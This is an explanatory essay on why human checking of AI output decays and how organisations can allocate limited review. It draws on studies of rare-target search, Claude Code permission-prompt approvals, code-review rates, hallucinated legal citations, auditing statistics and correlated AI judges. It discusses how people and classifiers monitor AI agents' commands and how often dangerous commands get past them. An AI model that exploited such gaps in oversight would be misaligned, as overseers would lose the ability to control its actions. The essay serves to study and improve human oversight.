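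Psychologists have measured a related problem when people search for a visual target among similar objects. When Wolfe and colleagues cut the share of searches that contained a target from 50 to 1 per cent, the share of targets missed rose from 7 to 30 per cent, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Trained radiologists and airport security staff are also more likely to miss rare targets, as *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* notes. Targets in their work can be very rare, with three or four cancers for every 1,000 women screened in North America, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*.

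People may miss rare targets because they expect to find nothing, so they give up sooner and need more convincing when they see something. That would be partly a reasonable response to the odds. But Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, found evidence of inattention. They analysed data from 60 people who had each searched 1,420 displays for a letter T among Ls. The T appeared in 10 per cent of displays for one group and 50 per cent for the other. After a quarter of the searches, the software asked people whether they had been thinking about the task.

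People were less accurate when their minds had wandered, and in most of the researchers' analyses mind-wandering accounted for most of the difference between the groups. The researchers relied on people's own reports of what they were thinking, but the result still suggests that people often miss rare targets without having decided to take the risk.

An analyst who has decided to skip a check can say so, and the department can decide whether it agrees. But if her mind wandered while she read the passage, she will probably report in good faith that she checked it.

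Telling people to be more careful may not help much. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies, including forcing people to respond more slowly and having two people search together. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, only one increased detection. That remedy mixed in short periods when targets were common and people received feedback, and it also led to more false alarms.

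Comparing a claim with a passage takes more reasoning than spotting a letter, so the effect may be larger or smaller in office work. If it carries over, a better AI system lowers *d* as well as *p*. If *d* falls from 0.8 to 0.6 as errors become rarer, a check is worth 0.36 minutes instead of 0.48 when one claim in 100 is wrong. An analyst who continues to check from a sense of duty spends six minutes on each briefing and still misses four errors in ten.

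A conspicuous failure can make people start checking again for a time, as Viana and colleagues found among graduate student workers. According to an opinion essay in Social Europe, VG, Norway's largest newspaper, published an AI-written summary in 2023 that said the footballer Erling Haaland had been shot. A photographer had taken pictures of him as a Viking, and the model had misread one word. At the Norwegian papers the essayist works with, an editor now reads every summary before publication, but the essayist expects an editor who finds nothing wrong for a month to begin skimming.

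The same essay raises Bainbridge's concern about skill. It cites an experiment in which Turkish secondary-school pupils practised mathematics with an AI tutor. Pupils whose tutor gave answers did worse in a later exam than pupils who had never used it, but those whose tutor gave only hints did no worse. The pupils were learning a subject for the first time, so an experienced analyst would probably lose less skill, but a new analyst who has only signed AI-written briefings may never learn that maintenance bills grow as buses age.

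### Approving an agent's commands

Some coding agents ask for permission before they run a command, so their users make the same kind of decision many times a day. The AI company Anthropic reports in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approved 97 per cent of these prompts but rejected 39 per cent of the plans the agent presented for approval.

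The approval rate does not by itself show that people were careless. Most commands are routine, and if three in 100 deserved a refusal, a perfect reviewer would also approve 97 per cent. The rejected plans do not show how well people catch errors either, because a user may reject a sound plan when she prefers another approach. She can also judge a plan by comparing it with what she wanted, but to judge a command she has to know what it will do to her files.

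Planting an error measures more directly whether people check. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company. The testers knew they were in a coding study, but not which behaviour it would measure. Partway through each session, Anthropic changed the text of one permission prompt to a clearly dangerous command. Only the displayed text changed, so approving the command had no effect. Anthropic then gave the same commands to its *classifier*, a program that automatically decides whether to block an action.

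| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Testers stopped 13.6 per cent of the dangerous commands and the classifier stopped 89 per cent. Testers stopped only six of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier allowed, so adding a human check to the classifier would have helped little in this test. The comparison covers only dangerous commands, and Anthropic does not report how many harmless ones the classifier would have blocked.

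Testers blocked about 17 per cent of the planted commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. This looks like habit or fatigue, though after 50 harmless prompts testers also had reason to expect the next one to be harmless. The testers who reached 50 prompts may also have been those who clicked fastest. The decline explains only a small part of the problem, because more than four in five testers approved the dangerous command even near the start.

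These results come from a company explaining why it had made automatic approval the default, and the classifier is its own product. The testers also worked in an environment built for the study, with none of their own code at risk, so *L* in the decision rule was close to zero for them. A developer with a live customer database might read more carefully. But the testers knew someone was evaluating them, which usually makes people more careful.

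In ordinary use, many developers had already stopped checking some commands altogether. About half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let certain commands run without a prompt. Across all versions of Claude Code, 62 per cent of users had either turned on a mode that skips permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for certain commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

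### Interrupting instead of approving

People who turn off the prompts may still be watching. An earlier study, Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), tracked how supervision of Claude Code changed as users gained experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions. By 750 sessions, this had risen to more than 40 per cent.

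But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent for people with around ten sessions. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts work until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.) Anthropic concludes that experienced users move from approving each action to watching the work and stepping in when necessary.

An interruption is better evidence of attention than an approval, since anyone can click "approve" without reading. But many interruptions have nothing to do with errors. In a sample of 500,000, users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32 per cent). In another 17 per cent, the agent was slow, had stopped responding or was doing too much. If experienced users had the same mix of reasons, they interrupted to supply context or a correction in about 3 per cent of turns.

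Anthropic gives other explanations for the trend. Experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input. New users start with approval prompts switched on, so some of the change may just be people adjusting their settings. The study doesn't measure how many errors either kind of supervision caught.

In software that customers built on Anthropic's models, people supervised complex tasks less often than simple ones. They were involved in some way in 87 per cent of tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67 per cent on the most complex. Anthropic used Claude to classify the calls and found that it sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none, so the true figures may be lower.

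Watching and interrupting an agent also works better for software than for briefings, because a developer can run the code and see whether it fails. If the agent misreads the second bus report, the analyst sees no error and has no reason to interrupt.

### More work than reviewers can read

An organisation can end up checking a smaller share of its work even if every reviewer does as much checking as before. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied a software company whose chief technology officer set a target in June 2025 of using AI to double the number of *pull requests* per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, which colleagues usually review before the company merges it into the product. The researchers analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

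The company reached its target in the tenth month. By then there were 3.1 times as many pull requests in total as in early 2025, but only 1.5 times as many people reviewing them. The share that received any human review fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share in which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39 to 21 per cent. The next table converts these percentages into approximate numbers.

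| What happened to the pull request | For every 100 at the start | In the same length of time at the end |
|---|---|---|
| A person reviewed it and commented | 39 | 65 |
| A person approved it without comment | 50 | 146 |
| No person reviewed it | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

People commented on about two-thirds more pull requests than before, roughly matching the growth in the number of reviewers. The median reviewer still commented on about three a month. The audit rate fell because the amount of code grew faster than the amount of reviewing. The median pull request also grew, from 35 changed lines to 61, so each took more reading.

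A reviewer may approve without comment after reading carefully and finding nothing wrong, so not all of those 146 approvals were careless. But the median reviewer's approvals without comment roughly doubled, and reviewers probably didn't have twice as much time to read.

In part, the company chose to have people check less by giving much of the reviewing to software. The share of pull requests that received an automated AI review rose from about 19 to 84 per cent, and late in the study the company began to approve some changes automatically.

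He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. Perhaps the missing reviews would have caught few errors, in which case the decision rule would support dropping them. But neither measure covers defects that nobody has noticed yet, or code that will be hard to maintain. The company was also unusually well placed, with no spending limits on AI tools and a lot of new code, so results may differ at other companies.

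*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports that 41 per cent of surveyed developers felt pressure to review code faster than before. Developers also said that the size and number of AI-assisted pull requests strained their attention and led to shallow or missed reviews.

Competition can add to the pressure. Murray's *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify its outputs* summarises an economic model by Catalini, Hui and Wu in which AI makes work cheap to produce but not to check. Companies then have a reason to use the work before anyone has finished checking it, because waiting would let competitors get ahead. This argument is theoretical, but data from He and colleagues fit its first step.

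### Checks that nobody counts

The software company's target counted merged pull requests, whether or not anybody had read the code. A manager who looked only at that number would have seen the gain in output but not the decline in human review.

A similar target in the analyst's department would affect some checks more than others. By the earlier estimates, a briefing takes her 91 minutes, so she can finish five in a day of about seven and a half hours. If her manager asks for ten, she has about 45 minutes for each. The request, the linked checks and the repairs take 31 minutes, leaving 14 for the search for omissions, which needs an hour. She will probably cut that search first, because a briefing that omits the finding on battery replacement looks just as finished as one that includes it.

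Nobody would have to order her to do this. She might believe she was still checking her briefings, because she would be opening all 12 links.

Some evidence suggests that people do check AI outputs. The essay in Social Europe cites a poll of more than 2,000 American workers in which 77 per cent said they reviewed AI-assisted work more carefully than work done by hand. But 57 per cent of managers in the same poll said they had fixed or redone work because a colleague had relied too heavily on AI. People may overstate how carefully they check, as the low click rates on source links suggest. Both answers could still be accurate if people check their colleagues' AI-assisted work more carefully than their own.

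### Assuming that someone else has checked

When several people share responsibility for a piece of work, each may leave the checking to the others. Psychologists call this *diffusion of responsibility*. Nizamani, Nizamani and colleagues (2026), in *Less Deliberate in Teams*, suggest this as one reason students checked AI output less in team projects. They surveyed 96 undergraduates on a data analysis course after three individual assignments and three team assignments.

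Reports of no verification rose from 7.4 per cent in individual work to 32.6 per cent in team work. Both figures pool all the answers, so they are the ones to compare. The paper also gives an individual figure of 12.2 per cent, which is the average of the separate rates for the three assignments.

Much of the rise is explained by how few students used a language model for the first team assignment. That assignment was to choose a topic and find data, which required no coding, and only 39.6 per cent of students used a model for it. The rest had nothing to verify. Among students who had used one, reports of no verification rose only from 3.7 to 8.1 per cent across the assignments. Nizamani and colleagues also report that the share of users who ran tests fell from 59.5 to 20.5 per cent, but the first team assignment involved no code to test.

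Even this smaller change does not show that the teams' work went unchecked. Students reported what they had done themselves, so if one member of a team of four tested all the code, the other three would report running no tests. The survey therefore cannot distinguish teams that divided the work sensibly from teams that overlooked testing. The researchers did not test their explanation directly.

Diffusion of responsibility can cancel the benefit of a second reviewer. Suppose one analyst catches four errors in five when she works alone. If an equally careful colleague checks the briefing separately, only one error in 25 will get past both. But if each relaxes because of the other and catches only half the errors, one in four will get through, compared with one in five for a single careful reviewer. This assumes that they miss errors independently. If they tend to miss the same ones, as two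 people who know little about old buses would with claim 7, even more will get through.

Interviewees in *Level Up!* said that code reviewers find it hard to decide how much to review, and how deeply, when they don't know how the author used AI. Some authors also took less responsibility for code that AI had written. A reviewer may look only at the code's overall design because they assume the author has read it, while the author submits it unread because they expect a reviewer to see it.

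### The Sullivan & Cromwell filing

Lawyers have a strong reason to verify citations, because the judge and the opposing side can look up every one. Yet in April 2026, the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell had to apologise to a New York bankruptcy judge for an emergency motion in the Prince Global Holdings case. The motion contained fabricated or incorrect citations and misquoted authorities, according to Law360's *Sullivan & Cromwell Alerts SDNY To AI Errors In Ch. 15 Case* (2026). The firm said some of the errors were AI "hallucinations".

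Sullivan & Cromwell already had policies and training on the use of AI when it submitted a court filing containing hallucinated material (Legal IT Insider, *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises for hallucinated material in court filing*). Andrew Dietderich, who co-heads its restructuring practice, told the judge that the firm had not followed its protocols or properly reviewed the citations (Bloomberg Law, *Sullivan & Cromwell Apologizes to Judge for AI Hallucinations*, 2026). The firm's standard review before filing then missed the errors (Bar and Bench, *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises to US court for filing errors*).

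The decision rule could hardly have justified skipping these checks, because looking up a citation takes a lawyer a few minutes at most, while an error could lose the client's case and damage the firm's reputation. The emergency motion may have left too little time, or the people who carried out the standard review may have assumed that someone had already followed the AI protocol. These are guesses, but either would explain how the errors passed two sets of checks.

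The opposing lawyers, from Boies Schiller Flexner, found the errors. They had good reason to look for mistakes instead of assuming that Sullivan & Cromwell had checked its citations. Most documents don't have a reader with such a strong reason to check them. Most of the peer reviewers in Xu and colleagues' survey did not check references thoroughly, and the head of the transport department will not open the reports that the bus briefing is based on.

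## How to spend limited human checking

When people can't check every AI output, an organisation has to decide which ones they check. Suppose the transport department produces 100 briefings a year with 12 claims each, and 2 per cent of the claims are wrong. That makes 24 wrong claims out of 1,200. The department could check claims at random, check the riskiest ones, use software to screen them first, or help its analysts catch more errors in the claims they check.

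### Checking at random

In a random sample, every claim is equally likely to be selected. If 2 per cent of claims are wrong, a random sample of 50 has a 36 per cent chance (0.98 to the power of 50) of containing no errors. A reviewer who checks all 50 perfectly therefore has a 64 per cent chance of finding at least one error, and would need to check 149 claims to raise that to 95 per cent. A reviewer who catches only four in five errors would need to check 186 for the same 95 per cent chance.

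If 149 perfect checks find no errors, the department can be fairly confident that fewer than 2 per cent of its claims are wrong. If they find three errors, the best estimate is 2 per cent, but the true rate could plausibly be between about 0.4 and 6 per cent. A sample of this size would probably reveal that the AI system had become much worse, but not that its error rate had risen from 2 to 3 per cent.

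Checking a sample of 149 claims, an eighth of the year's total, catches three of the 24 wrong ones on average and leaves the other 21 in the briefings. But sampling lets the department use an estimate of *p* in the decision rule instead of a guess, and it restores the warning that an analyst loses when she stops checking.

The department could save time by sampling whole briefings, because the checker then opens each report only once. But errors tend to cluster within a briefing, for example when the system misreads a table that several claims rely on. Statisticians allow for this by dividing the sample size by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of claims per briefing and *ρ* is the correlation between their errors. With 12 claims per briefing and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 2.1, so 149 claims from whole briefings estimate the error rate about as precisely as 71 claims drawn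 individually.

### Checking the riskiest claims first

Triage ranks claims by *p* × *d* × *L*, so that people check the ones where a check is likely to prevent the largest loss. The stakes are often easier to judge than the chance of an error, since the analyst usually knows which claim the department will base its spending on.

Confidence marks can help with *p*. In the earlier example, 12 of 240 claims were wrong, and software marked 24 claims, including eight of the wrong ones. Checking the marked claims would catch about six errors, while 24 random checks would catch one. In Mei and colleagues' study, people spent far fewer of their five checks on sound text when U-Lens set the priorities.

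With triage, the analyst learns nothing about the claims left unchecked. If the analyst checks only the 24 marked claims and finds eight errors, the whole set could contain anywhere from eight to 224 wrong claims. *Stratified auditing* avoids this problem by dividing the outputs into groups, checking a random sample from each and weighting the results by group size.

Suppose she checks 12 of the 24 marked claims and finds four wrong, then checks 54 of the 216 unmarked ones and finds one wrong. Five errors in 66 checks is 7.6 per cent, but this overstates the error rate because she checked half of the marked claims and only a quarter of the unmarked ones. Marked claims make up a tenth of the total, so the weighted estimate is 0.1 × 4/12 + 0.9 × 1/54, or 5 per cent, which is the true rate.

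*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) tested this method on multiple-choice questions with known answers. Each model gave an answer and a probability that the answer was right. These probabilities were often far too high. On one set of questions that included images, all eight models were overconfident on average, by up to 60 percentage points. The overconfidence does not bias the accuracy estimate, because the method uses the probabilities only to sort answers into groups and estimates each group's accuracy from random checks within it.

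The researchers simulated 5,000 audits of GPT-5.5's answers to 8,000 questions, of which it got 80.5 per cent right. Each audit checked only 200 answers. When larger groups of questions received proportionally more checks, the estimate of accuracy was typically off by 2.46 percentage points. When every group received the same number, it was typically off by 4.56 points, because too many checks went to small groups and too few to large ones.

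The standard formula gives an error of about 2.8 points for a simple random sample of 200. Stratifying well therefore saved about 50 checks out of 250, and giving every group the same number of checks was worse than not stratifying. The savings could be smaller for briefings, where the person checking may also make mistakes.

A department that wants to catch errors and know how many remain can use most of its checks on the riskiest claims and keep a fixed share for a random sample of the rest. Without the random sample, nobody would learn how common confident errors like claim 7 are. But because the sample finds so few errors, the department would drop it first when time was short.

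### Machine checkers and base rates

Software can check every claim and pass the suspicious ones to a person. How often its flags are right depends on the *base rate*, the share of all claims that are wrong. This table is for a checker that flags 90 per cent of wrong claims and 10 per cent of sound ones.

| Per 1,000 claims | 2% wrong | 30% wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong claims flagged | 18 of 20 | 270 of 300 |
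| Sound claims flagged | 98 of 980 | 70 of 700 |
| Share of flags that are right | 16% | 79% |
| Wrong claims among those not flagged | 2 of 884 | 30 of 660 |

The checker can be worth using even when five flags in six are false alarms. With the earlier figures for *d* and *L*, checking a flagged claim at the lower base rate saves 7.4 minutes on average, which justifies even a six-minute search through a PDF. Checking an unflagged claim saves only about seven seconds. At the higher base rate, checking an unflagged claim saves more than two minutes, so those are worth checking too when source links are available.

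False alarms do more harm when a flag amounts to an accusation. Academic conferences now use software to look for invented references, and ICLR rejected papers in 2026 after confirming that they contained some. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) is a collection of 2,526 references for testing such software. Some are sound, and others have faults such as an invented title or the wrong authors. The next table applies some of the measured rates to 1,000 references, 20 of them faulty, a base rate the researchers consider realistic for a conference.

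| Checker | Faulty references flagged, of 20 | Sound references flagged, of 980 | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looking up the paper's digital identifier | 4 | 42 | 9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10 | 49 | 16% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18 | 158 | 10% |
| GPT-5.1 | 17 | 403 | 4% |
| GPT-5.1 with database searches | 19 | 468 | 4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 18 | 688 | 3% |
| Fixed rules, then Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 20 | 36 | 35% |

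Gemini 2.5 Pro has the highest share of correct flags among the independent checkers, but it misses half the faulty references. A conference that wanted to catch nearly all of them would do better with Claude Sonnet 4.6, if it had people to check 176 flags per 1,000 references.

Giving GPT-5.1 access to databases increased false alarms because the model tended to flag a reference as soon as one database had no record of it. No database covers everything, so Kim and colleagues recommend flagging a reference only when several databases lack it and sending doubtful references to a person.

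The last row of the table shows results for a program that applies fixed rules and passes only uncertain references to the language model. The researchers developed the program alongside the test, so they treat its results as an upper limit on what the approach can achieve.

These rates vary too much for an organisation to rely on published figures. Claude Opus 4.7 wrongly flagged 7 per cent of sound references in May 2026 and 15 per cent of the same references in September. GPT-5.1 wrongly flagged 41 per cent of the sound references in the main test and 76 per cent of those to papers published after its training data ended.

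The base rate may also be much lower than 2 per cent. Xu and colleagues found about one invalid citation in 3,000 in published papers. At that rate, only about one in 300 of Gemini's flags would be right. About three in ten of the flags from their software were right, because it checked only titles and wrongly flagged fewer than one sound citation in 1,000. Neither approach would help with claim 7, which cites a real report for something that isn't in it.

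Machine checkers can also be a poor way to estimate an error rate. Suppose an AI judge accepts 95 per cent of right answers and 40 per cent of wrong ones. If 80 per cent of the answers are right, the judge is correct 88 per cent of the time and accepts 84 per cent of answers. Correcting for its errors gives the true share of right answers, (0.84 − 0.40) / (0.95 − 0.40) = 0.8, but people must first check answers to measure the 95 and 40 per cent rates. By Choi and colleagues' formula, reaching a given precision this way takes about 50 per cent more human checks than using human checks alone.

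In one set of experiments, using an AI judge could reduce human checks for only six of 56 pairs of models on text questions, and for none on questions with images. It worked best when a strong model judged a much weaker one.

### When valid items are rare

Sometimes most outputs are wrong and people are looking for the few that are right, as when an AI system produces many attempts at a difficult mathematical proof. Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) argue in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* that a checker for such a task should first limit how many valid proofs it rejects, since rejecting one may mean losing a discovery. Within that limit, it should reject as many invalid proofs as possible.

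The number of proofs an expert has to read for each valid one found is

1 + (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*) / (*p*(1 − *f*)),

where *p* is here the share of proofs that are valid, *r* is the share of invalid proofs that the checker rejects, and *f* is the share of valid proofs that it wrongly rejects. If one proof in ten is valid and *f* is 5 per cent, an expert reads 6.8 proofs per valid one when *r* is 38 per cent and 3.8 when *r* is 70 per cent.

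Those two values of *r* come from a test on university competition problems. The lower one is for a model that judged each whole solution 16 times and voted. The higher one is for OSVerify, a program by Nie and colleagues that uses the same model. It first searches for possible errors in the whole solution and in smaller and smaller parts of it. Then it classifies each possible error separately, 16 times, as imaginary, minor or serious enough to invalidate the proof. The program rejects the proof if it classifies any one error as serious in enough of those 16 attempts.

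The model was better at judging a specific objection than a whole proof. On research-level problems, its score for separating good from bad was 0.68 for whole proofs and 0.90 for objections, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Across three sets of problems, OSVerify left experts with 46 per cent fewer invalid proofs to read than voting did, and 57 per cent fewer after further training.

These figures are optimistic because the researchers set the rejection threshold using the same valid proofs they used to measure the results. An organisation would have to set its threshold using past cases and hope that new ones were similar. Mathematicians also agree more readily on what invalidates a proof than officials do on what makes a briefing misleading. There is some evidence from practice, though. OSVerify found mistakes in all 11 of the OpenAI mathematics preprints it reviewed, and human experts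 confirmed them. The papers' main conclusions still held after corrections.

In the bus briefings, wrong claims are the rare ones, so the department would reverse the rule. It would first limit how many wrong claims may pass unread, then flag as few claims as that limit allows. A checker could also raise specific objections, such as "Does the passage cover older buses?", which the analyst could settle faster than the question of whether claim 7 is right.

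### Checkers that make the same mistakes

A second AI system is a weak check if it tends to misread the same things as the first. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) measured how often AI judges err together when choosing the better of two responses. Their main panel had ten judges, made from five small models with two prompt styles each. The average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.21. Under the same formula as for claims from one briefing, the ten judges are equivalent to 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21), or about 3.5, independent ones.

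Three leading models from different companies (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5) were right 91 to 93 per cent of the time on one set of comparisons, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. They made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as they would have with independent errors. Two checkers that each miss 10 per cent of errors would both miss 1 per cent if their misses were independent, but 6 per cent if their misses had a correlation of 0.56.

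Using a different company's model may not solve the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more alike between models from the same developer and between more accurate models. But Hossain and colleagues found about the same correlation between leading models from different companies (0.42) as between three Gemini models (0.40).

Using a different kind of model may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with models built specifically to make such judgements, and found that the two kinds tended to make mistakes on the same cases. Passing cases from one kind to the other brought only small gains.

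Mixing strong and weak models made the errors more independent, but the mixed panel of 11 had a correct majority 91.5 per cent of the time, compared with 93.3 per cent for the three leading models alone. Accuracy matters more than variety if the extra judges are poor. The department would probably gain more from a checker with different information, such as one that opens the fourth report itself, or from a mechanic who knows how maintenance bills grow with age.

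### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

A person who simply adopts the AI's answer is also a weak check. *Cognitive forcing* means designing an interface so that people have to think before they can accept an answer. In the best-known experiment, from Buçinca and colleagues' *To Trust or to Think* (2021), people looked at photographs of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to reduce carbohydrates. A simulated AI named the right ingredient 75 per cent of the time.

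Some people saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to decide first, click a button to see the suggestion, or wait 30 seconds for it. The researchers analysed data from 199 people and found no significant differences between these three forcing designs, so the table combines them.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the AI's wrong ingredient when it erred | – | 64% | 48% |
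| Chose the right ingredient when the AI erred | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Chose the right ingredient overall | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Forcing people to think made them less likely to follow the AI's mistakes, but people who never saw the AI's answer did much better on the questions it got wrong. Forcing also brought no clear gain overall. The averages imply that when the AI was right, people who were forced to think were right about 67 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for people who saw the suggestion at once, so the forced group probably rejected more good advice. That group also found the system more complex, though they were about as willing to use it often.

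Newer studies give mixed results on whether it helps people to decide before seeing the AI's output. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026), 70 clinicians diagnosed written cases with a version of GPT-4. Those who decided before seeing the AI's output scored 82 per cent and those who saw it first scored 85 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. Both groups did better than clinicians with conventional resources (75 per cent). On the final diagnosis and next steps, clinicians who saw the AI's output first scored about nine points higher than those who decided first.

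The AI alone scored about as well as the clinicians did with it, so they had little to lose by following it. The trial is therefore weak evidence about systems that are often wrong. Clinicians who followed the instructions to decide first took 723 seconds per case, 92 seconds longer than those who saw the AI first.

The order also affected the AI's answers. In a sample of cases where the clinician decided first, the AI's supposedly independent list included all three of her initial diagnoses 48 per cent of the time, compared with 3 per cent when the AI went first. A person who wants a second opinion from an AI system is better off waiting for its reply before sharing her own answer.

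In another study, of AI advice on skin conditions, seeing the AI's answer first made people more likely to defer to it. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports this effect among both physicians and laypeople in a group of nearly 800, but does not give its size.

People can still be influenced by an AI's answer after forming their own. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists made an estimate, saw the AI's, and then gave a final one. They gave their own estimate and the AI's roughly equal weight, whether or not the AI's advice would improve their answer, and they relied more on the AI's under time pressure.

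In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested cognitive forcing on tasks closer to the bus briefing. They gave 214 people five writing tasks, each with an AI's plan and draft. Before the final review, one group answered questions about the plan's assumptions, a second answered questions about what would happen if a step changed, a third answered both kinds, and a fourth answered none.

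People who answered questions about the assumptions accepted the fewest faulty drafts, and the paper concludes that these questions reduced overreliance the most. But the difference was statistically significant only when compared with people asked about changed steps, and there was no clear difference from people asked no questions. After the researchers adjusted for differences between participants and tasks, people asked about the assumptions were less likely to judge the drafts correctly than people asked no questions. The study is therefore poor evidence that such questions help. Participants found the questions about changed steps more helpful, so asking staff which prompts they like would be a bad way to choose.

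To reach her own full answer before seeing the AI's, the analyst would have to read four reports and write the briefing herself, which was Woods's objection. She could instead skim the reports' summaries and note the main findings before she opens the AI's briefing. She could also use those notes to check the briefing for omissions.

### Planted errors

None of these methods shows how many errors the analysts miss. An organisation can measure this by planting errors in known locations. Airport security services do this by inserting images of weapons into X-rays of real bags, and Anthropic did it when it showed testers a dangerous command.

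Suppose the department plants 20 errors in a batch of briefings, and its analysts find 12 of them along with 30 real errors. If they catch real errors at the same 60 per cent rate, the briefings contained about 30 / 0.6 = 50 real errors, about 20 of which remain. With only 20 planted errors, the detection rate could plausibly be from 36 to 81 per cent, so the number of real errors could be between 37 and 83. If the department planted 100 errors and the analysts found 60, that range would narrow to about 43 to 60, but the analysts would have to deal with 100 false claims.

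The estimate also depends on whether the planted errors are as hard to find as the real ones. Suppose the analysts find nine of the ten planted wrong figures but only three of the ten planted claims that, like claim 7, go beyond their evidence. If the 30 real errors they found were 27 wrong figures and three such claims, the estimated total is 27 / 0.9 + 3 / 0.3 = 40. If they were 18 wrong figures and 12 such claims, it is 18 / 0.9 + 12 / 0.3 = 60. The department should therefore plant several kinds of error and estimate the total for each kind separately.

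Realistic errors are hard to plant. Most of the faulty references in HALLMARK come from changing one detail of a real reference, and few of these have more than one fault, whereas faulty references from published papers usually have several. Ghosh and colleagues planted one plausible error in each of three tasks, such as an unnecessary or illogical step in the plan, and people's accuracy differed significantly between every pair of tasks. A department that planted only one of those errors could have judged the same reviewers very differently depending on which one it chose.

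Planted errors may also improve checking because they make errors less rare. The one successful remedy in Wolfe and colleagues' search experiments did the same for the targets people were looking for. If analysts know some errors are planted, they may check more carefully than usual, so the measured detection rate will apply only while the planting continues. The department also has to keep a list of every planted error and remove those the analysts missed before any briefing reaches someone who might act on it.
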